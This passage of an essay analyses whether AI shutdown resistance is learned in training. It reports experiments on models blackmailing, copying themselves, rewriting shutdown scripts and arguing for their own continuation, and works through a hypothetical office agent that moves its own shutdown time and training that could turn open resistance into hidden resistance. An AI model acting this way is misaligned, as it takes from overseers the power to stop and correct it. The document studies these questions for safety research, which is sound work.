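If self-protection came mainly from reasoning about means, giving a model more room to reason ought to increase it. In Migliarini and colleagues' controlled comparisons, it did the reverse:

| Model | Rate with little or no reasoning | Rate with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |

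The two versions of Qwen3-30B also differ in training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. One pair of DeepSeek models showed a small difference in the other direction, with 39.9% without reasoning and 44.2% with it. Still, the results suggest that much of the bias is a quick response that disappears when a model works through the numbers.

These results are less informative about reasoning from a goal to the means of reaching it. The question in the test is which system performs better, and careful thought about it favours the upgrade. If staying in operation really would help a model reach its goal, careful thought might favour resistance.

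The blackmail scenario is closer to such a situation. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. Before choosing blackmail, the model wrote that being decommissioned "would permanently end that capability," which is almost exactly the argument from instrumental convergence. But a model can also learn to write such arguments from science fiction or essays about AI risk, and the reasoning in its output did not necessarily cause its choice.

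After further training, a model facing the same situation still listed blackmail among its options, but it rejected blackmail as a breach of its values and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. The model could still connect shutdown with its goal, but the training had changed how it acted on that connection.

Readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post disagreed about this distinction. One argued that the maths test does show a model reasoning about means, because it has to finish its task and can't do so after a shutdown. On this view, a clear instruction temporarily outweighs that reasoning but doesn't remove it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might discover. A co-author of the post replied that the behavior is limited to a particular task. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, the person who writes the prompt can also tell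 it that shutdown always comes first.

The reader was not reassured by this, since a model could work out the value of staying in operation afresh for each new goal. They disagree about whether people will be able to control future models' goals through instructions. The maths experiments can't settle that, because the models had a small task and a clear order of priorities.

### Training the behavior in and out

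In 2023, Ethan Perez and colleagues found an early sign that training can strengthen self-protection when they asked language models multiple-choice questions about their goals and shutdown. According to Davaripour's summary, larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, more often expressed a preference for avoiding shutdown. Rating a chatbot's answers doesn't normally involve threatening to switch it off, so the increase was presumably a by-product of something else that the training rewarded. However, a model that expresses these preferences may not act on them.

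It is difficult to find the cause of a difference between finished models, because developers change many things at once. The same difficulty applies to tests such as He and colleagues' *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), in which models must choose between benefiting people and benefiting themselves. Training copies of one model in different ways is more informative.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights. They trained it to imitate single answers that another model, GPT-4.1, had written to questions such as "Are you alive?" One set of answers argued for the AI's continued operation. A second set made the argument more explicit and more personal, pointing to the context and unfinished work that would be lost. In a third, the AI no longer had a personal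 stake, but the answers still recommended keeping it running for practical reasons.

The researchers then tested the models in 36 conversations about events such as shutdown, replacement and migration to a new system. Another model played the user for up to eight turns, and a judge scored self-preservation from 1 to 10. The models trained on the most explicit personal reasons scored highest. In one conversation, set at a university help desk during an account migration, the user repeatedly asked the model for a short incident note. The model kept recommending that the university leave it available during the change, and the judge scored this 8.

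So a model can become self-protective without ever being interrupted. None of the training answers caused or prevented a shutdown, yet the behavior spread to longer conversations that the examples had not covered. This is strong evidence that imitating text is enough to produce self-protection, at least in a small model. But developers of ordinary chatbots don't deliberately write such answers, and the behavior was limited to persistent advocacy, without deception or refusal to comply. The third set of answers also gave reasons for continuing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the examples.

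Including reasons in training examples also seems to help when developers try to train self-protection out of a model. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down opportunities to misbehave, in scenarios much like their tests. Its average rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice worked as well as their largest set of test-like scenarios, even though these conversations were less like the tests.

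Training a model on scenarios like the tests can make the training look more successful than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues don't treat that as a guarantee because the tests cover only a limited range of situations.

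Self-protection learned from text may also outlast some later training. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy found that fine-tuning on ordinary examples could erase a behavior a model had learned by imitation, but the behavior lasted better if the model had first trained on documents about the principles behind it. They also cite work on Gemini that traced many of its safety-related properties to pretraining and imitation more than to later reinforcement learning. That finding suggests that self-protection comes more from text than from rewards for finishing tasks, though it concerns safety-related properties in general, not resistance to shutdown.

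### Do the laboratories' models meet interruptions in training?

The island inference assumes that some systems train without threats, but outsiders can't easily check whether a leading language model is one of them. The shutdown scenarios that Anthropic used to train Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 don't clearly fit the definition of a threat, because the shutdown is part of a story and the training episode doesn't end when the character is switched off.

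Real interruptions could be more common and much more mundane. A coding agent may run out of time, reach its output limit or lose its connection to a server. A time limit that the agent can see and extend would count as a threat, but a sudden server failure would not.

Anthropic's short account of how it trained Claude Opus 5 describes the data sources, the filtering and the values the company aimed to instil in later training, but does not mention interruptions. To judge whether this training was threat-free, researchers would need to know how often episodes ended early, what warning the model had, whether it could delay the end and how the interruption affected its reward.

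## Can self-protection arise without ever having been selected?

A lizard that bolts from a passing shadow is acting on reflex, without working out what would happen if it stayed. It has that reflex because lizards without it left fewer young, or because it has had narrow escapes of its own. Someone who leaves a party early after hearing that the last bus goes at nine can see what will go wrong and act before it does, even if they have never missed a bus.

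A self-protective reflex develops only through some history with the danger or something like it. But an agent can also protect itself by planning, which requires only general knowledge and the ability to predict, and it can pick those up anywhere. The island inference therefore works best if self-protection in AI systems is a reflex, since a training history without threats might make no difference to whether a system plans to protect itself.

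The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in response to the objection that people seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI systems will not share. He replies that some versions of this objection ignore the actual argument, which is that power helps with almost any objective, not that AI systems will take after people. He has more sympathy for a stronger version, which holds that nobody was trying to keep evolution from producing creatures that seek power, and that developers who do try to prevent power-seeking in AI may find it fairly easy.

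### A stop at noon

A hypothetical office agent has completed thousands of training tasks without interruption. A user asks it to convert 200 files to a new format. It starts at ten and converts 50 an hour, so it should finish at two. At eleven it reads a message saying that the IT department will switch it off at noon. The agent has access to the calendar that sets the shutdown time. It predicts that 100 files will be left over if it does nothing and none if it moves the shutdown to three o'clock, so it moves the shutdown.

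Nothing in that reasoning is about survival. An agent that had never met a full disk could work out in the same way that it should free some space before going on. Let F be the value of the finished job to the agent, H the value of the half-finished job, p the chance that a delay succeeds, and d whatever the agent loses by delaying. It favours delay when:

p × (F − H) > d

If F is 1, H is 0.5 and p is 0.8, the agent will delay the shutdown as long as it loses less than 0.4 by doing so. Sharadin explains in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The formula uses the simplest account, in which an action promotes a goal by making success more likely.

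The rule has the same form as the one for when avoidance is beneficial in training, where the gain was qR − c. But q was the probability of interruption in training, so it was zero if interruptions never happened. The noon agent estimates the probability of interruption from a message it has just read, and the absence of past interruptions doesn't lower that estimate.

The inference requires four things:

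- A goal that reaches past noon. If the agent cares only about working well until someone stops it, the unconverted files don't matter to it, and F and H are equal.
- Knowledge of the stop. An agent that hasn't read the message, or doesn't understand that a shutdown ends its work, has nothing to plan around.
- An available action. If the agent can't reach the calendar or cause a delay in some other way, p is zero.
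- No stronger preference for complying. If the agent cares enough about doing what the IT department wants, d is above 0.4 and it stops at noon.

A trained network may not have a goal. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow notes that most technology works without desires, except in a loose sense, and asks why smart technology should be different. He then sets this doubt aside, as do the researchers who have tried to prove that agents will avoid shutdown.

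### Counting goals

The noon agent has a known goal, but the theorems on this subject concern agents whose goals are unknown. They estimate how many of the possible goals would favour avoiding shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) proves an influential theorem of this kind for agents that always do whatever is best for their goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the idea to agents that don't always act optimally.

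Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent controlling him values one of these three endings at 10, another at 5 and the last at 0. There are six ways to assign the numbers, and death gets the 10 in only two of them. In the other four, the agent stays alive because two of the three endings require it, although nobody gave the agent any reason to value life.

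The general result concerns any procedure that turns settings, such as a list of values, into choices. The procedure is retargetable from one group of outcomes, A, to another group, B, if rearranging the settings can turn every choice of A into a choice of B. If n different rearrangements do this, and they never produce the same new settings twice, then, leaving ties aside:

share of settings that lead to B ≥ n / (n + 1)

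In the Pac-Man example n is 2, so the share is at least two-thirds. The agent doesn't have to be good at reaching its goals. The result holds for a simple procedure that learns from trial and error and for one that picks an ending at random, but not for one that chooses death whatever its settings.

The theorem predicts survival for agents if the settings give values to outcomes, but not if they give values to immediate actions. At the start of the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine that all except climbing down a ladder lead to death. Agents that only react, taking the action they value most, die under at least four-fifths of the possible settings. Agents that plan, choosing by what eventually happens, go down the ladder under most settings because many more outcomes lie beyond it.

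In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli thought that the agents of the time were not dangerous in this way, because they could not learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. One well-known algorithm could not get out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. That reassurance no longer applies, because OpenAI's o3 has rewritten scripts that were about to shut it down.

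Training, however, favors goals that fit the rewards rather than picking at random from all possible goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the goals for which the agent's behavior in training was the best possible. Several goals can pass this test. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit the rewards equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

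Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down. Training never included shutdown or the new places the agent could go instead, so a goal can give them any value and fit the training equally well. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives a goal that leads it to avoid shutdown. This is because the agent can collect that state's value repeatedly but can be shut down only once. Each such state gives a different swap, so if there are n of them, at least n/(n + 1) of the fitting goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For nine states, that is at least 90%.

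How many states count depends on γ, which again sets how much later rewards matter to the agent. If the agent can enter a state on step t and stay there for good, the state counts when:

γᵗ⁻¹ / (1 − γ) > 1

This includes states up to 22 steps away when γ is 0.9 and up to 459 steps away when γ is 0.99. In the office example, a goal that extends past noon has the same effect.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that every goal that fits its training is equally likely. They also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, and the agent looks far ahead. Finally, they assume the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training.

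Some of these assumptions are restrictive. The agent in the off-switch gridworld lost a point for every step, and an agent facing only such losses would do best to stop. The office agent violates the last assumption because, after delaying its shutdown, it would go back to converting files, much as it did in training, so the theorem doesn't cover one of the most ordinary kinds of interruption.

### Objections and replies

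Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's choices by counting the states each option leaves open. Suppose that instead of switching the agent off, people send it to "Dreamland", a large network of states that it can never leave and where it can do only harmless things such as count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favour going there, which would give developers an easy substitute for shutdown. If one replies that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would choose.

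This is a serious problem for the theorems but not for the office example, because that agent's job is to convert files, and it can't do that by counting sheep.

Thorstad also doubts that the swapped goals are realistic. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he might have done to her doesn't make it more likely. Similarly, a system that has learned a fair amount about human values is unlikely to end up with an arbitrary rearrangement of them. This is a strong objection to treating every fitting goal as equally likely, especially for language models, whose training text is full of human values. It is weaker for a small network that has seen only coins and walls.

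His main target is the claim that AI agents will disempower humanity, and he objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem is really about avoiding shutdown. That objection matters less here, because avoiding shutdown is the behavior the island inference is about. But his distinction between what would help an agent and what it would choose still applies. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Likewise, a delay can be useful to an agent without the agent choosing it.

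Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws her desires at random, and works out what she would probably do. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. If nothing followed from the choice between complying and resisting, knowing that she is intelligent would not help us predict which she would pick.

He does find three biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If she is equally likely to want any of the prizes most, the probability that she passes up the first is again n/(n + 1), where n is the number of later prizes. Here n is nine, so the probability is 90%.

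Sia's preference for more choices can still put her life at risk. In another of Gallow's examples, she can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. She is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices.

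Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible of Bostrom's proposed subgoals. It could lead a system to resist being modified, or being shut down so that people can modify it. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to both Gallow and Thorstad. Once an agent is destroyed, it can no longer affect what happens. If it survives, it can do nothing and let events take the same course, but it also has other options. Extra options can't make its best option worse, and for some goals they make it better. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose survival than destruction. If survival lets it improve its chances of whatever outcome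 it prefers, it is almost certain to choose survival, and will accept at least a small risk to do so.

Tarsney acknowledges that this is idealised. Nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities and opens others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the theory predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

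The proof's weak point is its assumption that a survivor can get the same result by doing nothing. Suppose the office agent moved its shutdown to three o'clock and then sat idle from noon. It would leave the same 100 files unconverted as an agent that had stopped on time, but it would also have overridden the IT department. If the agent cared about that, it would not regard the two results as the same, and the proof would not apply. Gallow deliberately allows for such desires, since real agents can care about what they do as well as what comes of it. The theorems can show that staying in operation is useful for many goals, but not how much a particular trained system cares about complying.

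### Persistence that carries over

Training could also produce self-protection indirectly, through correlated selection, in which selecting for one trait changes another. For example, merino sheep bred only for nervousness also had fewer twins. Similarly, a system rewarded for working around broken commands and missing files may become more likely to work around a shutdown.

A very small network is enough to show how. Suppose it looks for a way around a problem with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where:

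z = w₁ × (something is blocking the task) + w₂ × (a person has ordered a stop)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. With both weights at zero, the network looks for a workaround half the time. Thousands of episodes with broken commands then raise w₁ to 3. None of these episodes contains a threat such as a shutdown order, so the second bracket is always 0, and w₂ receives no gradient and stays at zero. When the first shutdown order arrives, it also blocks the task, so both brackets are 1 and z is 3. The network tries to get around the order 95% of the time. If pretraining had instead left w₂ at −6, the same episodes would have kept it there, and the network would try only 5% of the time.

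Large networks may treat a shutdown order as one more obstacle in this way, but this is a conjecture. Some language models have worked around a shutdown notice to finish a maths test, which is consistent with the conjecture but also with other explanations.

There is better evidence that trained behavior in general can carry over where nobody intended it to. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then caused deforestation in new surroundings. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, and notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems. That seems right for mixing up keys and chests, but it is less reassuring about shutdown, because shutdown does block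 the task and a more capable system is better able to recognize that.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) suggests another way that training could strengthen something developers didn't intend. If a very capable system has an unintended goal and predicts that its supervisors will penalise bad behavior, it behaves well during training, and the reward it earns reinforces that goal. The argument is about future systems, and it can't explain how planned self-protection begins, because it assumes that the system already plans around its supervisors.

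An experiment could distinguish a habit of persistence from planning by making a shutdown help the agent finish its task. Suppose the office agent learns that a restart at noon will move it to a faster machine, where it will finish by one o'clock instead of two. If it is planning, it should accept the restart, but if it only has a habit of pushing past whatever stops its work, it may still resist.

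### Hinton's subgoal and Boudry's chess programs

Geoffrey Hinton claims that a sufficiently intelligent agent will derive survival as a subgoal when it plans. Boudry rejects this claim. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he responds to the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. They argue that farmers breed animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals.

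Boudry answers that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for greater ability. The programs are now far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He concludes that a desire for self-preservation must either be programmed directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

In a 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that learned it was about to be replaced and copied itself to the new server. He told the audience that it really didn't want to be shut down. According to Quanta Magazine, transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research show that the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and had said that nothing else mattered. They also gave it a company email that announced the shutdown and explained how it might copy itself.

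The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell offered Quanta two counterexamples. A person who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't start gathering resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. And nobody worries that Sora, a program that generates videos, will try to prevent its own shutdown while making one. The four requirements help to show what these examples have in common and where they differ:

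| Example | Goal that reaches past the stop | Knowledge of the stop | Available action | Preference for complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Only until the game ends | None | None | Makes no difference |
| Sora | Only until the video is done, if at all | None | None | Makes no difference |
| Apollo's chatbot | Given in the prompt | Given in an email | Given in an email | Weakened by the prompt |
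| Person fetching coffee | Yes | Yes, if someone objects | Yes | Usually strong |

A chess program receives a position and returns a move. However strong it becomes, it can't plan around a power switch that it has no information about and no way to affect. Boudry's example is good evidence that ability alone doesn't produce self-protection, but it is weak evidence about a capable agent that reads messages and can edit a calendar. His conclusion is also too strong if it covers self-protective behavior as well as desire, since the office agent would delay its shutdown even though nobody programmed it to survive and it didn't go through generations of blind selection.

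Apollo's chatbot met all the requirements, but the researchers had supplied what it needed to meet them. Its behavior shows that a model can connect its goal with staying in operation when the prompt makes most of that connection for it, though imitation of familiar stories could produce the same behavior. It is not evidence that a model would come up with such a goal unprompted, or that it wants to survive. Hinton may be right that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it has to keep running to finish its work, but whether it then resists being shut down depends on its other goals.

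People on a coffee run have the knowledge and the means to protect themselves, but they hold back because other things matter more to them. Mitchell's example is therefore a good answer to the idea that any goal leads to unlimited self-protection. It is a weaker answer to the idea that a goal leads to some self-protection, because someone called back to their desk with the cup half full might well say "one minute" and finish pouring.

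The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta that a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a living body, much as Heylighen argues. Quanta concludes from Di Paolo's account that self-preservation has to be the core goal, not a subgoal. That may be true of caring, but the office agent can delay its shutdown without caring about existing. If its task never ended, it would have a reason to keep resisting shutdown.

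### What island animals can tell us about plans

The Astell quolls lost their avoidance of dingo scent, whereas the office agent has no such specific response to lose. Its plan draws on reading, prediction and calendar use, all of which ordinary office work rewards. Under the multipredator hypothesis, a remaining predator maintains unused defences, but converting files is enough to maintain everything the agent needs to avoid shutdown.

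Island tameness may help us understand one of the requirements, knowledge of the stop. A quoll that doesn't recognise a dingo's scent as a sign of danger won't run from it, however fast it is. An agent that learns only from its own episodes could be just as slow to learn what a shutdown signal means. Similarly, KataGo still predicted a win with high confidence when it was about to lose its ring of stones. A language model doesn't have to learn about shutdown from experience, because its training text includes explanations of it and the model can learn from a single message when to expect one.

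The island evidence therefore applies reasonably well to small agents that react to what they encountered in training. It has almost no bearing on an agent that has a lasting goal, understands a shutdown message and can act to prevent the shutdown. Such an agent stops on time only if it prefers complying to finishing, and years without a predator don't give an animal a comparable preference.

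## Would removing threats from training produce a system that accepts shutdown?

Removing threats from training probably would not, by itself, produce a system that accepts shutdown. If a developer leaves every interruption out of training, the system does not learn from the reward either to resist shutdown or to accept it. The developer could instead use compensated interruption, which stops the system but gives it the reward it would have earned by finishing, or acceptance training, which penalises the system whenever it resists.

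Suppose a system already has a habit of dodging shutdown, perhaps from pretraining. When it sees a warning, it uses a trick that always works and lowers its reward by 0.01. Finishing the task earns a reward of 1. Warnings appear in 5% of episodes, except in threat-free training, which has none. In acceptance training, a system that stops earns nothing, and one that dodges receives a penalty of 2.

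| Training | Effect of dodging when a warning comes | Average effect per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-free | No warnings come | 0 |
| Compensated interruption | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Acceptance training | 1 − 0.01 − 2 = −1.01 | −0.0505 |

Acceptance training opposes the habit about a hundred times as strongly as compensated interruption does, and threat-free training doesn't oppose it at all. The earlier condition for when avoidance increases net reward, qR − c, applied to a precaution that lowers reward in every episode, whereas this habit lowers reward only when a warning triggers it.

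### How each kind of training could fail

Training without threats selects for whatever helps with the task, which may include persistence. It neither strengthens nor weakens a response that only a shutdown warning would trigger, so the first real warning may bring out behavior nobody has seen before. A system without such a response could still plan to avoid shutdown.

The best case for threat-free training is that a model may accept shutdown out of ordinary obedience. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that models handle new situations by recognising familiar features in them. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to respect people's requests may also respect its first request to shut down. This is plausible for a language model that has followed many instructions, but its training also rewarded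 finishing the task, which conflicts with obeying a shutdown request. Thorstad sees merit in giving models plenty of experience with shutdown requests during training.

Compensated interruption discourages avoidance only because avoidance wastes effort. If dodging takes no effort, the system gets the same reward either way and the habit can persist. The compensation also has to be accurate. If the developer gives a reward of 0.9 for an interrupted task that would have yielded 1, dodging gains 0.09. If the developer gives 1.1, the system does better by getting itself interrupted. Safely interruptible learning rules avoid some of the need for accurate compensation by changing how an agent learns instead of what reward it receives.

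A system trained with compensation may learn only that one kind of warning, in one setting, makes no difference, and may still protect itself when it meets a real threat. Similarly, an animal can get used to a harmless visitor and still run from a dog. If the system's goal is to finish the work rather than to get the reward, compensation doesn't address that goal, because shutdown still leaves the work unfinished.

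Acceptance training selects for stopping when warned, at least where somebody would notice a refusal. In the example, dodging gains 0.99 before the penalty, so a penalty of 2 discourages it only if the developer catches at least about half of the attempts. Attempts that are hard to spot go unpenalized, so the training could replace open resistance with hidden resistance. The training may also generalize poorly to threats that look different from the ones it used, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's training against blackmail did.

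Acceptance training can also go too far. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses an agent from earlier work whose reward is negative everywhere except in a shutdown state, where it is zero. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but useless.

### Why acceptance training resembles fox breeding

Domestication is a better comparison for acceptance training than tameness on islands, because in domestication people choose the tame animals. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, and his colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the work after his death. In each generation, the researchers tested how young foxes reacted to a person and bred from the tamest few. They limited the foxes' contact with people so that the animals wouldn't simply get used to them. Within several generations,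 some foxes wagged their tails at people and whined for attention, and after some decades most of the selected line did.

The experiment is useful here because its foxes came from fur farms, where foxes had lived in cages for generations without predators. Farmers killed them for their fur, but a fox could do nothing to prevent that, so wariness didn't help it survive. In the terms used here for AI, the farms had plenty of interruptions but no threats. Yet most farm foxes still cowered from people or tried to bite them. Life without avoidable danger had left much of their fear in place, and breeding for tameness then removed it quickly.

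The contrast is imperfect because the foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders may already have favoured calmer animals before the Siberian researchers began. If so, the remaining fear had persisted despite some selection against it as well as the lack of predators.

Belyaev's team also bred a separate line of foxes for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more aggressive. Breeders get more of whatever they select, and here they selected a reaction to a test. The foxes had no way of knowing what the test was for, but a language model might be able to infer the purpose of such a test, since its training data may include writing about them.

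### Who does the selecting?

If acceptance training is a kind of domestication, it lasts only as long as people control how the systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich use biologists' most common criterion, under which a population is domesticated while people control its reproduction and goes feral when it regains that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. By this standard, AI is still firmly domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models and copying itself with small changes.

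Hendrycks expects competition to weaken this control. In his slides on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he describes natural selection as stronger when there is more competition and more variety among systems. Human supervision is slow and expensive, so competition rewards giving AI more autonomy, and people can lose control without anyone deciding to give it up.

Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Hendrycks's conditions (variation, inheritance and unequal success) also hold when people breed spaniels, but his prediction of selfishness fits selection that nobody directs. This is a good objection to the claim that selfishness follows from the conditions alone, but it doesn't show that competing companies will keep selecting for docility, especially if customers pay more for systems that never give up on a task.

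Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction in a paper on "evolvable AI" in April 2026. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, in a "breeder" scenario people set the criteria and control reproduction, whereas in an "ecosystem" scenario selection arises from an open environment. They see danger in both scenarios. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their warning that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Escape doesn't require great intelligence, since even the rabies virus can manipulate its hosts.

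The two sides disagree about how close current AI is to an ecosystem. Müller and his co-authors point to models that anyone can download and modify, where users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, just as thousands of farmers bred the crop varieties of the Middle Ages without a central plan. He adds that breeders' differing tastes make it less likely that every lineage ends up with the same bad trait. He also sees breeding in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agents and keeps promising versions, because the agents succeed by passing coding tests that people chose.

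Boudry is right that none of this is blind selection, but a system can come to resist shutdown without it. If one company among many rewards persistence too heavily, its customers may have trouble switching off its products, whatever the other companies prefer.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether an AI system could deceive its breeders by working out what they select for and hiding its selfishness. They answer that this argument is nearly circular, because a system must already be selfish to form a selfish plan to deceive. Their answer counts against the claim that selection created the selfishness, but it is less reassuring about acceptance training, because a self-protective tendency could come from pretraining text or from planning and so already exist when the penalty is applied. Boudry later added that AI companies respond to deceptive behavior by retraining their models, which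 makes deception a disadvantage. This holds only for deception that the companies notice.

Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that he condensed his objections into a commentary for the journal that published the original paper. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) maintain that even fully controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a very complex system only by its behavior and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

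A short calculation supports them. If a system resists shutdown with probability p in each independent test, then:

chance of seeing no resistance in n tests = (1 − p)ⁿ

About 300 shutdown tests without resistance rule out a resistance rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such tests. Both figures assume the system behaves in tests as it does in use.

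Müller and colleagues also cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit prompting. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution but think it could lead to an ecosystem. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Boudry and Müller's group largely agree on what to do, since both want to prevent AI systems from replicating without human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

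### A market that made agents worse at arithmetic

The debate has been mostly theoretical, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put language models under selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. In each round, every agent tried the same long multiplication problem and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

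One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another charged agents one unit for every token they wrote and nothing for mistakes. An agent that started with 1,000 units and wrote about 300 tokens per problem would go bankrupt in about five rounds. Average token use in that market fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones, even though the market did not penalise accuracy.

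The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so scheming can't explain the change. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which the program removed agents at random. Accuracy in those populations rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewording itself may have favoured more careful instructions.

The two markets produced opposite results, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view that outcomes depend on what people select for. But a breeder who chose only on price also got a trait that nobody wanted, which is what Müller and colleagues worry about in breeding for intelligence. The experiment did not directly test shutdown, and the researchers chose two traits they already knew were linked. It is still unknown whether a talent for finishing tasks is linked to resisting shutdown in the same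 way.

### Training for indifference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to be indifferent to how long they run. He starts from a proof about agents that can affect whether someone presses their shutdown button. The proof assumes that an agent has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown.

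Either preference causes trouble, so Thornley suggests removing both. His proposed agent would prefer one outcome to another only when the two take the same amount of time. It would try to do well in both a short run and a long run but have no preference between them.

According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind by reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins, and pressing a button postponed their shutdown. The training reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, which pushes it to choose between lengths at random. The researchers then scored the agents on two measures, where P(l) is the probability of a run of length l:

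neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins collected in runs of length l / the most an agent could expect in that length)

Suppose a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the agent can collect at most one coin in a two-step run and two in a five-step run. An agent that presses the button half the time and always collects as many coins as it can scores 1, the maximum, on both measures. Cullen and colleagues' agents scored close to 1 on both.

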